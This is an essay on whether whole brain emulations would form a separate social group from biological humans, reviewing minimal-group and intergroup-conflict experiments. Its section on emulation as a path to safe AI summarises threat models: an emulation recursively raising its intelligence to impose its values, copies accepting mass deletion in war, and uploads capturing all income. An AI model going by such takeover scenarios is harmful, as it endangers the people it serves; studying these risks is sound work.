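# Would Emulated Minds See Themselves as a Separate Group from Biological Humans? What Social Identity Theory Predicts

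## What an emulated mind is, and why its loyalties are in question

A whole brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. Nobody has made one. People who write about the idea have mostly asked whether it could work, whether the copy would be conscious, and how a large population of copies would affect the economy. Fewer have asked whether the copies would still think of themselves as human or come to see themselves as a separate group. Psychologists have spent more than half a century studying how ordinary people sort one another into "us" and "them", and that research gives us some basis for an answer.

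An emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain. In *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning the brain's structure in detail and building the model from the scan. The model would then run on a computer, connected to a virtual or robotic body so that it could see, speak and act. If this worked, the emulation would answer a question the way the scanned person would have answered it. That person is the emulation's original. People living in the bodies they were born with, including originals, are biological humans.

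An emulated mind is a copy of a particular brain, which sets it apart from other digital brain models and from chatbots. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to model the human brain using recordings of volunteers who watch scenes and describe them, but its goal is to predict how human brains respond, and it will not produce a software copy of any volunteer. A chatbot is even further from an emulation, because it is an artificial mind that was not copied from any particular brain. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the emulation field, says that emulation means replicating the architecture that gave rise to a behaviour, while a large language model is at most a simulator of what brains do.

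An emulation would differ from its original in some basic ways, including its substrate (the material a mind runs on), which would be computer chips instead of neurons. Some people already consider that difference decisive. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, she would not be alive in a meaningful sense.

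Its speed could also change. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson describes some minds that run at a thousand times human speed and others that run at a thousandth of it, with hardware cost roughly proportional to speed. To a mind at the faster speed, one ordinary day would feel like about two years and nine months, and a biological human's ten-second pause in conversation would feel like nearly three hours.

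Anyone who held an emulation's file could copy it. Each copy would wake with the same memories but have separate experiences from then on. All the emulations descended from one original make up a copy clan. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes saving an emulation at its most alert, starting a copy from that saved state for each short task, and deleting the copy when the task is done.

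### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The largest brain that anyone has mapped completely, neuron by neuron, is a fruit fly's. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the newest such map, or connectome, which covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. A team under the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, with Google and others, took about a decade to produce it. Researchers also have a recent map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and a whole-brain dataset for the larval zebrafish is on its way. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly's, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

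A brain map must also be turned into a working model. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published in March by the company Eon Systems, describes one attempt. The team took an existing model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, and joined it to a simulated body. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the matching sensory neurons activate and the brain model updates. A small set of neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the body, then steers the simulated body. Its movement changes what the fly senses next, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. The simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

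The demonstration is impressive, but Eon Systems says openly that much of the fly's behavior does not come from the emulated brain. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, and the team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects outputs such as turning speed. The simulated eyes send input to the brain but barely influence what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The team also cautions that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can recover everything a fly does. Evidence from a simpler animal suggests that wiring alone is not enough. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, notes that scientists have long had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but still cannot emulate its brain activity.

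Loyalty depends on the missing pieces. An emulated person who could not learn would not remember who had insulted her the day before, and she probably could not form an attachment to a new group or drift away from an old one. A copy that lacked these pieces would not be an emulation in the sense that matters here.

The most thorough review of progress towards brain emulation, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on that goal. It does not cover consciousness or the preservation of personality. The short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at the level of single cells. Models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive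 within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030, but even at that price a single human connectome would cost something like $100 billion.

Much of the cost of mapping a brain is human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. Forecasts are rough. Researchers expect a complete mouse map in 10 to 15 years, and Hanson put cheap human emulations "within perhaps a century". Both could arrive sooner, because AI is taking over some of the checking.

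### The case that emulations would be safer

Some of the interest in emulation has come from people who worry about artificial minds. Anna Salamon explained their reasoning in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued, roughly, that a sufficiently intelligent system rearranges the world to suit its goals, and that most of the enormous range of possible goals leave no room for us, so it is very hard to design a powerful AI that would want to keep people around. An emulation avoids that problem because its goals are those of someone its makers already know. Salamon said that emulations are a "relatively known quantity" and "have our values".

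She also argued that if the first country to build emulations were four years ahead of its rivals and could run them at a thousand times human speed, it would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. A more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, examines a similar hope, that emulation could scale up trusted human thinking while superintelligence is being developed.

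Shulman writes that a saved emulation has particular "motives, loyalties, and dispositions", which every copy shares at the start. Developers could put a copy through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect its software, and make more copies only of the candidates they trusted. He suggests that humanity might do best to shape the character of early emulations by careful selection and cultivation.

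Hanson's argument for emulations coming first, in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, is more about humanity's legacy than safety. If emulations replace human workers before ordinary software does, he argues, economic and political systems will stay fitted to human-like minds for longer, so anyone who wants the future to contain things like typical humans should prefer that order. Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene have discussed whether emulation reduces or increases AI risk. According to Carboncopies' account of the conversation, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research would not necessarily speed up AI much. Their conclusion bears on a concern Salamon herself raised, that better brain imaging and neuron models might lead to brain-like AI before emulation.

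Shulman's paper cites two warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that an emulation might find ways to repeatedly raise its own intelligence and then impose objectionable values on everyone else. The other is that unrestrained competition among emulations could breed out happiness, humour and even conscious experience.

Most of these worries concern human values getting lost after the upload, through editing, competition or drift. Salamon says that once people start altering emulated brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". But an emulation that kept every motive its original had might still be a danger to biological humans, since the soldiers who went to war in 1914 all had human values. Salamon acknowledged this in passing when she remarked that having our values "has its downsides as well" and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

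Human wickedness is only part of the danger, and probably the smaller part. In *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter proposed learning from elephants, which neither hunt nor make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Armies also depend on soldiers' devotion to their own side. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and who as an emulation might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies took up her projects and commitments. Her motives are human, and many people would admire them, but they are still dangerous to whoever is on the other side.

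Shulman considers what this could mean in war. Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would see this as a disaster, since each would face a 90% chance of death. The loss would be tolerable to copies who accept deletion as routine and whom the victor can replace once it has built new hardware. Precautions against value drift do not help here. Shulman's copies accept deletion after a limited time, before experience can change their values, and are replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. This would preserve an emulation's partisanship as well as its kindness.

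In that example, the enemy is another population of emulations, not biological humans. So although the human-motives argument gives a reason to expect that emulations would care about people, it doesn't settle which people they would count as their own. An emulated nurse from Lisbon might feel closest to other Portuguese people, other nurses, her own copies, all emulations, or humanity at large, and any of these feelings would be consistent with human motives.

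### Group membership, and three separate questions

Psychologists call a group that a person counts as "us" an ingroup, and one that she counts as "them" an outgroup. Her social identity is the part of her self-image that comes from the groups she sees herself as belonging to. The idea is central to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain why people favour their own groups.

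Identification and salience are also easy to confuse. Identification is how strongly and lastingly a person is attached to a group. Salience is whether a category is shaping how she sees herself and others at a given moment. The nurse may hardly think about being Portuguese while she changes a dressing in a Lisbon ward, and think about little else during a World Cup match. Being Portuguese is more salient to her during the match, though her attachment to Portugal is much the same. A category can also be salient when people have little attachment to it. During a ten-minute hospital fire drill, people may see each other mainly as third floor or fourth floor, without forming any lasting attachment to their floor.

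In these terms, the worry about emulations involves three questions. The first is whether emulations would use "emulation" and "biological human" to sort the people around them. The differences in hardware, speed and copying make that seem likely, but people ignore many real differences, such as blood type, when they sort each other into groups.

Emulated minds might know that they are emulated without seeing it as an important part of who they are. Left-handed people are reminded that they are left-handed when they use scissors made for right-handed people, but few would mention it if asked who they are.

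Emulated minds might see themselves as a separate group without acting against biological humans. Most people are attached to a family, a town or a country without wanting to hurt their neighbours. Experiments have found that people give a little more to their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial, but that is very different from attacking the other group.

The words "because of it" matter, since emulations could do biological humans great harm without any group feeling. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, in Scientific American, argues that Hanson is too optimistic in expecting some biological humans to live on their investments at the edge of an emulation economy. It argues that uploads that clever should find a way to take all the income, and that biological humans would then go extinct without some sort of welfare. That may be right, but it could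 happen through ordinary competition, with each emulation pursuing its own interests and none thinking of emulations as a group. Social identity theory has little to contribute on that danger. It addresses the additional danger that emulations might treat biological humans worse because they are outsiders.

No emulated people exist to study, so the evidence on all three questions comes from biological people. The inference from them to emulations is strongest for an emulation that has just woken up, because an accurate copy would have its original's habits of trust and suspicion. It weakens as the emulation lives through subjective decades, perhaps at an unusual speed and mostly among its own copies. It weakens further if developers select and alter emulations for their work, as Shulman expects competition to make them do.

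## What the minimal-group experiments found

In the 1960s many psychologists thought that groups became hostile because they wanted the same things. Muzafer Sherif had divided boys at a summer camp into teams and set the teams against each other, and after several days the boys were prejudiced against the other team. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether prejudice required such conflict. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, writes that Tajfel and his colleagues planned to begin with groups that meant almost nothing and add one element at a time until people started to discriminate, but people discriminated before the researchers had added anything.

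Emulations and biological humans might compete for things like jobs, electricity or political power. Tajfel's experiments help us predict what happens if they don't, because they tested whether a label alone can make people favour those who share it.

### How the experiments worked

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reported two series of experiments with Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15. In one, which had 64 participants according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, the boys guessed how many dots had flashed onto a screen, and the experimenters told them they were, for example, "overestimators" or "underestimators". In the other, which had 48 participants according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, the boys looked at slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters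 told them they belonged with the boys who preferred one painter or the other. In both, the experimenters had actually assigned the boys to groups at random.

Each boy then worked through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys, never himself. He knew his own group, but he knew the recipients only by code number and group, such as member 51 of group X. The boys came from the same school and already knew one another, so without the code numbers a boy could have used the booklet to reward his friends.

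The booklets set out the choices as matrices, each a row of paired amounts from which the boy picked one pair. This is one of them:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Boy in other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
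| Own group's lead | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Each step to the right adds one point for the boy's own group and two for the other group. A boy who wanted to get the most for his group, or the most money out of the experimenters, should pick column 13, although it leaves the other group six points ahead. A boy who cared about equality should pick column 7. The only good reason to go left of column 7, where both recipients get less, is to put his own group ahead.

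Suppose a boy gives 11 points to his own group and 9 to the other when he could have given 12 and 11. His group loses a point, but its lead grows from 1 to 2. Some choices sacrificed more points. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Liking “Us” More Than “Them”* (2016) gives the example of a boy who chooses 8 and 3 when he could have given each group 13, so his own group loses five points.

Tajfel and colleagues found that the combined payment to the two recipients had no significant effect on the boys' choices. The amount going to their own group did have an effect, but the difference in payment between the groups had the clearest influence. The boys tried to maximise that difference even when it meant giving up other advantages.

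Concerns about fairness also strongly guided the boys' allocations, according to Otten, and *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) lists fairness among the influential strategies. When both recipients were in the same group, the boys split the points more or less evenly. They were a little less generous to two outsiders than to two members of their own group, even though being generous to the outsiders would have taken no points from their own group. On the whole, people in these experiments favor their own group while still trying to be fair.

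In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel tested whether the boys had favoured their own group because they thought that, for example, people who also liked Klee were similar to them. They told participants openly that the groups were random, and the participants still favoured their own. According to Tajfel and Turner, the random groups in that study influenced the allocations more than shared taste did when nobody mentioned groups. Otten reports that Brad Pinter and Anthony Greenwald later compared four procedures, including an openly random one and one in which participants only imagined being put in a group. All four produced similar favouritism in stated attitudes and reward allocations.

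Another possible explanation is that the participants were trying to please the experimenter, who hinted that the groups mattered by sorting people into them and then handing out a booklet about them. Tajfel and Turner replied that when researchers questioned participants afterwards, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that minority did not always act on it. They added that a hint can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't explain why people competed instead of cooperating to get the most money out of the experimenters. This dispute hardly matters for emulations, because if the boys had learned by the age of 14 that teams are supposed to compete, an accurate copy of one of them would believe it too.

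### Why a meaningless group matters to people

Social identity theory grew out of these results. Tajfel and Turner assume that people want to think well of themselves, which includes wanting their groups to compare well with others. A group can compare well only by being ahead of another group, which is why the lead mattered more to the boys than the total. The Klee and Kandinsky groups could be compared only on money, so they competed over it.

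Two of Turner's experiments support this account. In one, people divided money or points between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and kept relatively less when the stranger was in their own minimal group than when the stranger was in the other one. In the other, which he ran with Rupert Brown, children favoured their own group more when the other group's performance was relevant to judging how well their own had done. A child who was only trying to earn money for the group would have treated relevant and irrelevant outgroups the same way.

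Tajfel and Turner also set the condition that people must have made the group part of their own self-image, and say that it is not enough for others to define them as a group. An emulation who still thought of herself simply as a human being would have no separate group of emulations to favour, whatever her neighbours called her.

The main rival explanation is that people favour their own group because they expect something back. Each Bristol boy knew that other boys were also giving out money, and that some of their choices would decide his own payment. If he expected his own group to favour him, he may have felt he should favour them in return. Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, developed this idea, and Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko tested it in 2000. If the explanation is right, the minimal groups were not as free of self-interest as Tajfel intended.

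The evidence on reciprocity is mixed. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviews 84 minimal-group studies and cites one that traced the bias to expected reciprocity and another that contradicted it. The largest body of evidence comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), which pools experiments where people could give something up to help someone else. People favoured their own group more when the players' payoffs depended on one another, as the reciprocity account predicts. But they also favoured it in games where one player gives money away and the recipient can do nothing in return, which expected repayment does not easily explain. People probably favour their own group partly because they expect repayment and partly for other reasons.

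The two explanations lead to different predictions about emulations. If people favour their groups for the sake of self-image, emulations might favour one another even when they gained nothing by it. If people do it because they expect to be looked after in return, emulations should favour whoever they depend on. An emulation whose wages and electricity came from biological humans might then favour biological humans, while one who spent a subjective century trading mostly with other emulations would favour emulations.

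Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, offers an explanation that relies less on motives. Participants spend a few minutes on a strange task with almost no information. The recipients' code numbers are meaningless, so participants use group membership to make sense of the situation, and they can only do this by giving the two groups different amounts. If Brown is right, the favouritism depends partly on participants having no other basis for telling recipients apart.

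### How large the effect is, and who shows it

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu put the average effect at d = 0.32, which means that people cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one decision about an insider and one about an outsider at random, the insider would get the better treatment about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no favouritism. The effect is real, but someone watching a few decisions would have trouble noticing it.

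The average result in these experiments can hide big differences between people. A 2016 study by Rachel Kranton and colleagues, cited by Pechar and Kranton, found that not everyone discriminates. In 2020, the same research group reported that some people respond to group divisions repeatedly while others do not respond at all.

Differences in how much people care about group labels matter more for emulations than for biological humans, because emulations can be copied. A thousand biological people would have a mixture of temperaments, but a thousand copies of one person would all start with the same temperament. If the original ignored group labels or was a keen partisan, all the copies would be the same way, at least at first. The average from the experiments would therefore be a poor guide to a population of emulations copied from only a few people.

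The strength of the bias also varies by culture. Otten describes a comparison by Carl Falk and colleagues, who found that Americans favoured minimal ingroups more than Japanese participants did. Americans' higher self-esteem explained only part of the gap. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports on a 2025 study of 20 countries by Rima-Maria Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup. The study found the bias in every country, but its size varied, and a country's individualism and quality of government helped to predict that size. Most of the older studies used white, middle-class, Western students, so estimates of the effect's typical size may be too high or too low for the rest of the world.

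In Pechar and Kranton's review, thinking about loyalty or competition increased discrimination, and thinking about equality reduced it. Anything that made the group feel more meaningful, such as having chosen it or sharing its fate, also increased discrimination. A company would create a shared fate among its emulated staff if it told them they would all be kept or deleted together, and between emulated and biological staff if it put them on the same team and judged them on the team's results.

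### Favouritism without groups

In the original experiments, a boy in the other group had supposedly also given a different answer about the dots or the paintings. So the boys might have been responding to the group, or just to the other person being different from them. Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey tried to separate these two explanations in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025), a set of seven experiments with over 1,400 participants in the United Kingdom.

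Participants picked a painting, estimated the number of dots or flipped a coin. They then learned one other person's result on the same task and assigned money to that person. The experimenters never mentioned groups, but people still gave more to someone whose result matched their own, even when the result was a coin flip. In three of the experiments, which used a simpler measure than the matrices, people gave an average of 43.1% more to someone with a matching result.

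One of the experiments compared the two versions directly, with 238 people who were told about groups and 238 who were not. Ramsey reports in the slides *Group bias and discrimination* that the bias was qualitatively similar without groups. He suggests in the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) that noticing a difference triggers a conflict signal in the brain and negative feelings, while noticing a match feels better and leads to kinder treatment.

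This seriously challenges the idea that discrimination needs groups. It is less clear that it gets rid of groups altogether, since someone who has just flipped heads can think of "people who got heads" without an experimenter's help. It also has to be reconciled with Billig and Tajfel's finding that random groups mattered more than similarity. Perhaps similarity produces some bias and a group label can add to it. Ramsey says that he and Deschrijver are not claiming that groups and social identity are unimportant.

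If mere difference is enough to cause bias, an emulation could treat a biological human slightly worse without feeling that she belongs with other emulations. She might do it because he gave a different answer or took ten seconds to reply. By the same reasoning, she would be kinder to a biological human who agreed with her than to an emulation who didn't.

### Agreeing with a machine

Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, ran the dot-estimation version with 500 people in the United States. About half believed the other party was a person and the rest believed it was an AI agent, but there was no other party in either case. The researchers expected people to discriminate more against the AI, because many people distrust algorithms.

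They measured the bias with pull scores, which run from −12 to 12. For example, researchers present the matrix shown earlier twice, swapping the two rows the second time, so that column 13 now gives 25 to the participant's own side and 19 to the other. Someone who wants the biggest possible lead for her own side picks column 1 the first time and column 13 the second. Her choice has moved 12 columns, so she scores 12. Someone who wants to give away as much money as possible picks column 13 both times and scores 0. Someone who always picks the equal split also scores 0. Someone who wants the other side to lead by as much as possible would score −12. In Zhuang's version, one row showed what the agent would get if it had given the same answer as the participant, and the other showed what it would get if it had given a different answer.

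These were the scores of the 251 people who dealt with the AI agent:

| What the matrix set against each other | Mean pull score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring agreement, against giving the most in total | 3.46 | 5.29 |
| Favouring agreement, against giving equal amounts | 3.04 | 5.48 |
| Widening the gap, against giving as much as possible | 1.26 | 3.61 |

All three averages are above zero, so people rewarded the AI for agreeing with them. The lowest is for the most extreme strategy, in which a participant gives up points just to widen the gap. It amounts to moving a little over one column out of twelve. The standard deviations are larger than the means, which fits the finding that people differ a lot.

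Scores in the human condition were almost the same. The researchers estimated the effect of calling the agent an AI at 0.047, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. People who trusted AI more, or knew more about it, did not score differently. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that agreement mattered more than what kind of agent the other was.

The experiment gives only limited support for optimism about relations between emulations and biological humans. A pull score measures how much more people give for agreement than for disagreement, so someone who gave the AI less whatever it answered could get the same score as someone who didn't. Each participant dealt with only one agent, so nobody had to choose between a human and an AI. The experimenters also left it vague what an AI would do with the money. People rewarded agreement from humans and AIs equally, but they might still have favoured the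 human if asked to divide money between the two.

### From the experiments to emulations

The argument that emulations would favour one another has three premises. People give somewhat more to those who share a label with them, even a trivial one. An emulation would behave, at least at first, as its original would have behaved. And emulations would know whether they were dealing with an emulation or a biological human. If all three are true, an emulation who had to divide something between an anonymous emulation and an anonymous biological human would, on average, give slightly more to the emulation.

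The claim about trivial labels has the best support. Researchers have repeated the experiment for more than fifty years, in many countries, with random and invented groups. The effect is modest, and some people don't show it. The claim that an emulation would behave like its original is most likely to hold for one that has just started running.

Emulations would very likely know who was an emulation, though they might not identify with the label. The Bristol boys had no earlier opinion about whether they were overestimators, so they had no reason to reject the label. An emulation would remember thirty or forty years of being human. If she saw the biological stranger and the emulated stranger as two humans, both would be in her ingroup, and social identity theory would not predict that she would favour either. Deschrijver and Ramsey's results suggest that she might still favour whichever stranger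 seemed more like her. That could be the emulation, or it could be the biological human if they had grown up in the same city.

A substrate label would probably be enough to produce some favouritism in some emulations when it was the main thing they knew about the people in front of them. It doesn't follow that this label would have a stronger effect than others, because the same argument applies to all of them. It also predicts that the emulated nurse would favour Portuguese people and nurses. An experimenter could get the same result by sorting people by blood type, though nobody expects people to form political groups on that basis.

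Suppose an emulated nurse has to divide a bonus between a biological nurse from Lisbon and an emulated accountant from Osaka. The minimal-group experiments suggest she would be inclined to favour the first as a fellow nurse and the second as a fellow emulated mind, but not which inclination would be stronger. That depends on which label she is thinking of when she chooses, which the experiments didn't test because the boys in Bristol each had only one label to consider.

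## Favouring one's own group and harming another

Suppose the emulated nurse gives a bigger bonus to the accountant in Osaka than to the biological nurse in Lisbon because the accountant is emulated too. She may still think that biological nurses are as good as emulated ones, and she may wish this one well. Favouring her own group is different from thinking less of another group, which psychologists call derogation, and from wanting to hurt its members, which is hostility.

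Marilynn Brewer's *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) argues that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders do not necessarily go together. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which rated themselves above the others on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. The correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was about zero. One person they interviewed said, "we have our ways and they have their ways." Brewer took this as evidence against the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that the two attitudes were "common products of the same situation".

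Avoiding people is much milder than attacking them, so this is better evidence about dislike than about violence. But Brewer also points out that contempt usually makes people avoid others. Groups have despised each other for long periods without going to war, as long as they could stay apart, and conflict has often started when something threatened to bring them together. Emulations could not stay apart from biological humans, at least at first, because their computers would need land, electricity and repairs that biological humans controlled.

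Tajfel and Turner also distinguished derogation from hostility, citing experiments then under way at Bristol. They expected open conflict when one group actively prevents another from gaining a distinct and respected position, though nobody had tested this yet.

### Rewards and penalties

Every column of the Bristol matrix shown earlier gives points to both groups, so even a boy who favoured his own group still gave the other group something. In 1992 Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people to divide burdens instead, and according to Brewer the favouritism essentially disappeared. Mummendey and Otten (1998), in *Positive–Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination*, concluded that sorting people into arbitrary groups is enough to make them favour their own when they hand out good things, but not when they hand out bad ones. Otten reports the same pattern for opinions: people attribute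 more good qualities to their own minimal group, but they don't reliably attribute more bad ones to the other group.

One explanation is that people think it is more acceptable to be generous to their own group than to punish the other group. If so, people are still biased when they hand out penalties, but they hold the bias back.

The asymmetry holds on average, but not in every study. *Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (Buhl, 1999) pooled 52 results and found more favouritism with positive resources than with negative ones, but some with both. *Intra-group interaction and the development of norms which promote inter-group hostility* (Smith and Postmes) had people divide money first alone and then in groups that could talk, and also found more discrimination over rewards. But *Discrimination and the Positive-Negative Asymmetry Effect* (Amiot and Bourhis, 2003) found no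 asymmetry among 257 participants, who discriminated over penalties as well.

Iacoviello, Kulich and Spears (2023), in *A normative perspective of discrimination in the minimal group paradigm*, designed two choices that separate favouring from harming. In both, a participant could give 10 points to each of three people in her own group and three in the other. In the first choice, the alternative was 30 points for her own side and 10 for the others. In the second, it was 10 points for her own side and minus 10 for the others. Both alternatives put her side 20 points ahead, but only the second takes points from the other group. In an experiment with 410 people, both kinds of discrimination increased when the participant's own group approved of discrimination. This could matter a lot for a copy clan, because its members would begin with the same opinion about whether it is all right to punish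 outsiders. If they all thought it was, nobody in the clan would object.

The researchers also asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each unequal choice harmed the other group. The penalty averaged 5.65. The favour averaged 4.20, above the middle of the scale, although it gave the outsiders the same 10 points as the equal split. Biological humans who watched emulations being generous to one another might also feel harmed, even if they had lost nothing.

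### A game with two ways to help

In most real conflicts, people help their own side and hurt the other side with the same act. A soldier who fights for her country also fights against another, so we can't tell whether she is moved by love or by hatred. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, designed a game that separates the two motives.

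Two groups of three people play a game in which each player has some tokens and can keep each one or put it into one of two pools. Both pools pay the same amount to everyone in her group, including her, but one also takes money from everyone in the other group.

| What the player does with a token | She gets | Each of her two teammates gets | Each of the three outsiders gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
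| Puts it in the within-group pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the between-group pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A selfish player keeps her tokens. A player who cares about her teammates can use the within-group pool to give up one unit and get them two, without hurting anyone. The only reason to use the between-group pool is to hurt the other group or widen the gap between the groups.

Players put about 30% of their tokens into the harmful pool when it was the only option. When they also had the harmless pool, they put about 6% into the harmful one and gave more in total. Halevy and other colleagues later had groups play several rounds with only the harmful pool, so that the players had a history of hurting each other. When the harmless pool was then introduced, the players still mostly chose it.

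This result seems to count against social identity theory, because Tajfel's boys gave up points to stay ahead, while these players could have got ahead without giving anything up. However, the players were strangers who had just met in a laboratory, and the groups had no reason to dislike each other.

### Football fans and party supporters

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with people who did have a reason. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, mostly through fan websites. Each fan was grouped with two others from the same club, and the three played against three fans of their own club, an ordinary opponent or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund fans. The stake was €40, but the researchers paid only six of the 395 according to their choices.

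When some fans played Halevy's game, 23% of them chose to harm the other group, far more than in the laboratory. Rivalry doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the fans harmed bitter rivals no more than they harmed other groups.

Other fans played a new version, in which the between-group pool helped the outsiders instead of hurting them. A fan could now help both groups at no extra cost to himself. Still, 35% of the fans chose the pool that left the outsiders out, and the share rose to 60% when the outsiders were bitter rivals.

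Weisel and Böhm call this refusal "outgroup hate", which may be too strong a term, because a fan who doesn't want Schalke to have €40 may just want Dortmund to be ahead. But the Schalke fans miss out on the money whatever his reasons.

A second study used 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some played against supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, whom they regarded as morally opposed to them. Among the students who contributed anything, about half chose to harm the far-right group when they could, while the other half helped their own side without harming the other. When they could help the far-right group for free, 85% of contributors refused. Many students were reluctant to harm even a group whose views they found repugnant, but they were much more willing to deny it help.

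We can't be sure that the moral disagreement caused this. As Grigoryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, real groups that disagree about morality usually also have a history with each other, and studies of such groups can't separate the effects of the two. Emulations and biological humans would start with no such history, but they might soon disagree about morality, for example about whether a company that deletes a copy after an hour's work has ended a task or killed someone.

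Hatred of another group can also outweigh love of one's own. Eugen Dimant's *Hate Trumps Love* reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 people who loved or hated Donald Trump. Love for their own side affected how close people felt to one another, while hatred of the other side affected what they did, including whether they helped, harmed or cooperated. These results are compatible with Brewer's argument that ingroup love doesn't require outgroup hate, but they give reason to doubt that hatred is always the weaker motive.

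### What turns favouritism into harm

Some of the clearest evidence links hostility to perceived threat. Brewer describes a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. Participants who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, whom they saw as a threat, but identification was unrelated to their attitudes towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. Duckitt and Mphuthing concluded that attachment to one's own group goes with hostility when people see a conflict between the groups, and is otherwise more or less independent of it.

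More recent work also suggests that people do not treat all outsiders alike. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, ran five studies with 1,121 people whose groups were in real conflicts of varying intensity. They could measure a person's general kindness separately from her tendency to put her own group ahead of another. To their surprise, this second tendency varied with the outgroup they asked about. So an emulation who resented the company that owned her hardware need not resent biological humans in general, and she might hate a rival copy clan while getting on well with her original's family.

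Each group could easily see the other as a threat, since biological humans could cut off the emulations' electricity and emulations might take biological humans' jobs. Brewer notes that an imagined threat has the same effect as a real one, so neither group would have to do anything to frighten the other.

Groups also come into conflict when they want to be good at the same thing. If they value different things, each can feel superior in its own way. Emulations would start out with the values of the people they were copied from, so an emulated surgeon and a biological surgeon would both want to be the better surgeon. Brewer predicts that groups compete more sharply for status when they share a measure of worth. She also doubts that a common goal would help, because the groups would have to depend on each other before they had learned to trust each other, and each would worry about being exploited.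 Her view is more pessimistic than Sherif's, and it is more a prediction than a settled finding.

A politician who wants votes or power can deliberately make all of this worse by telling her followers that the outsiders are dangerous. People who trust mainly their own group will find it easy to believe her.

### Harm without hostility

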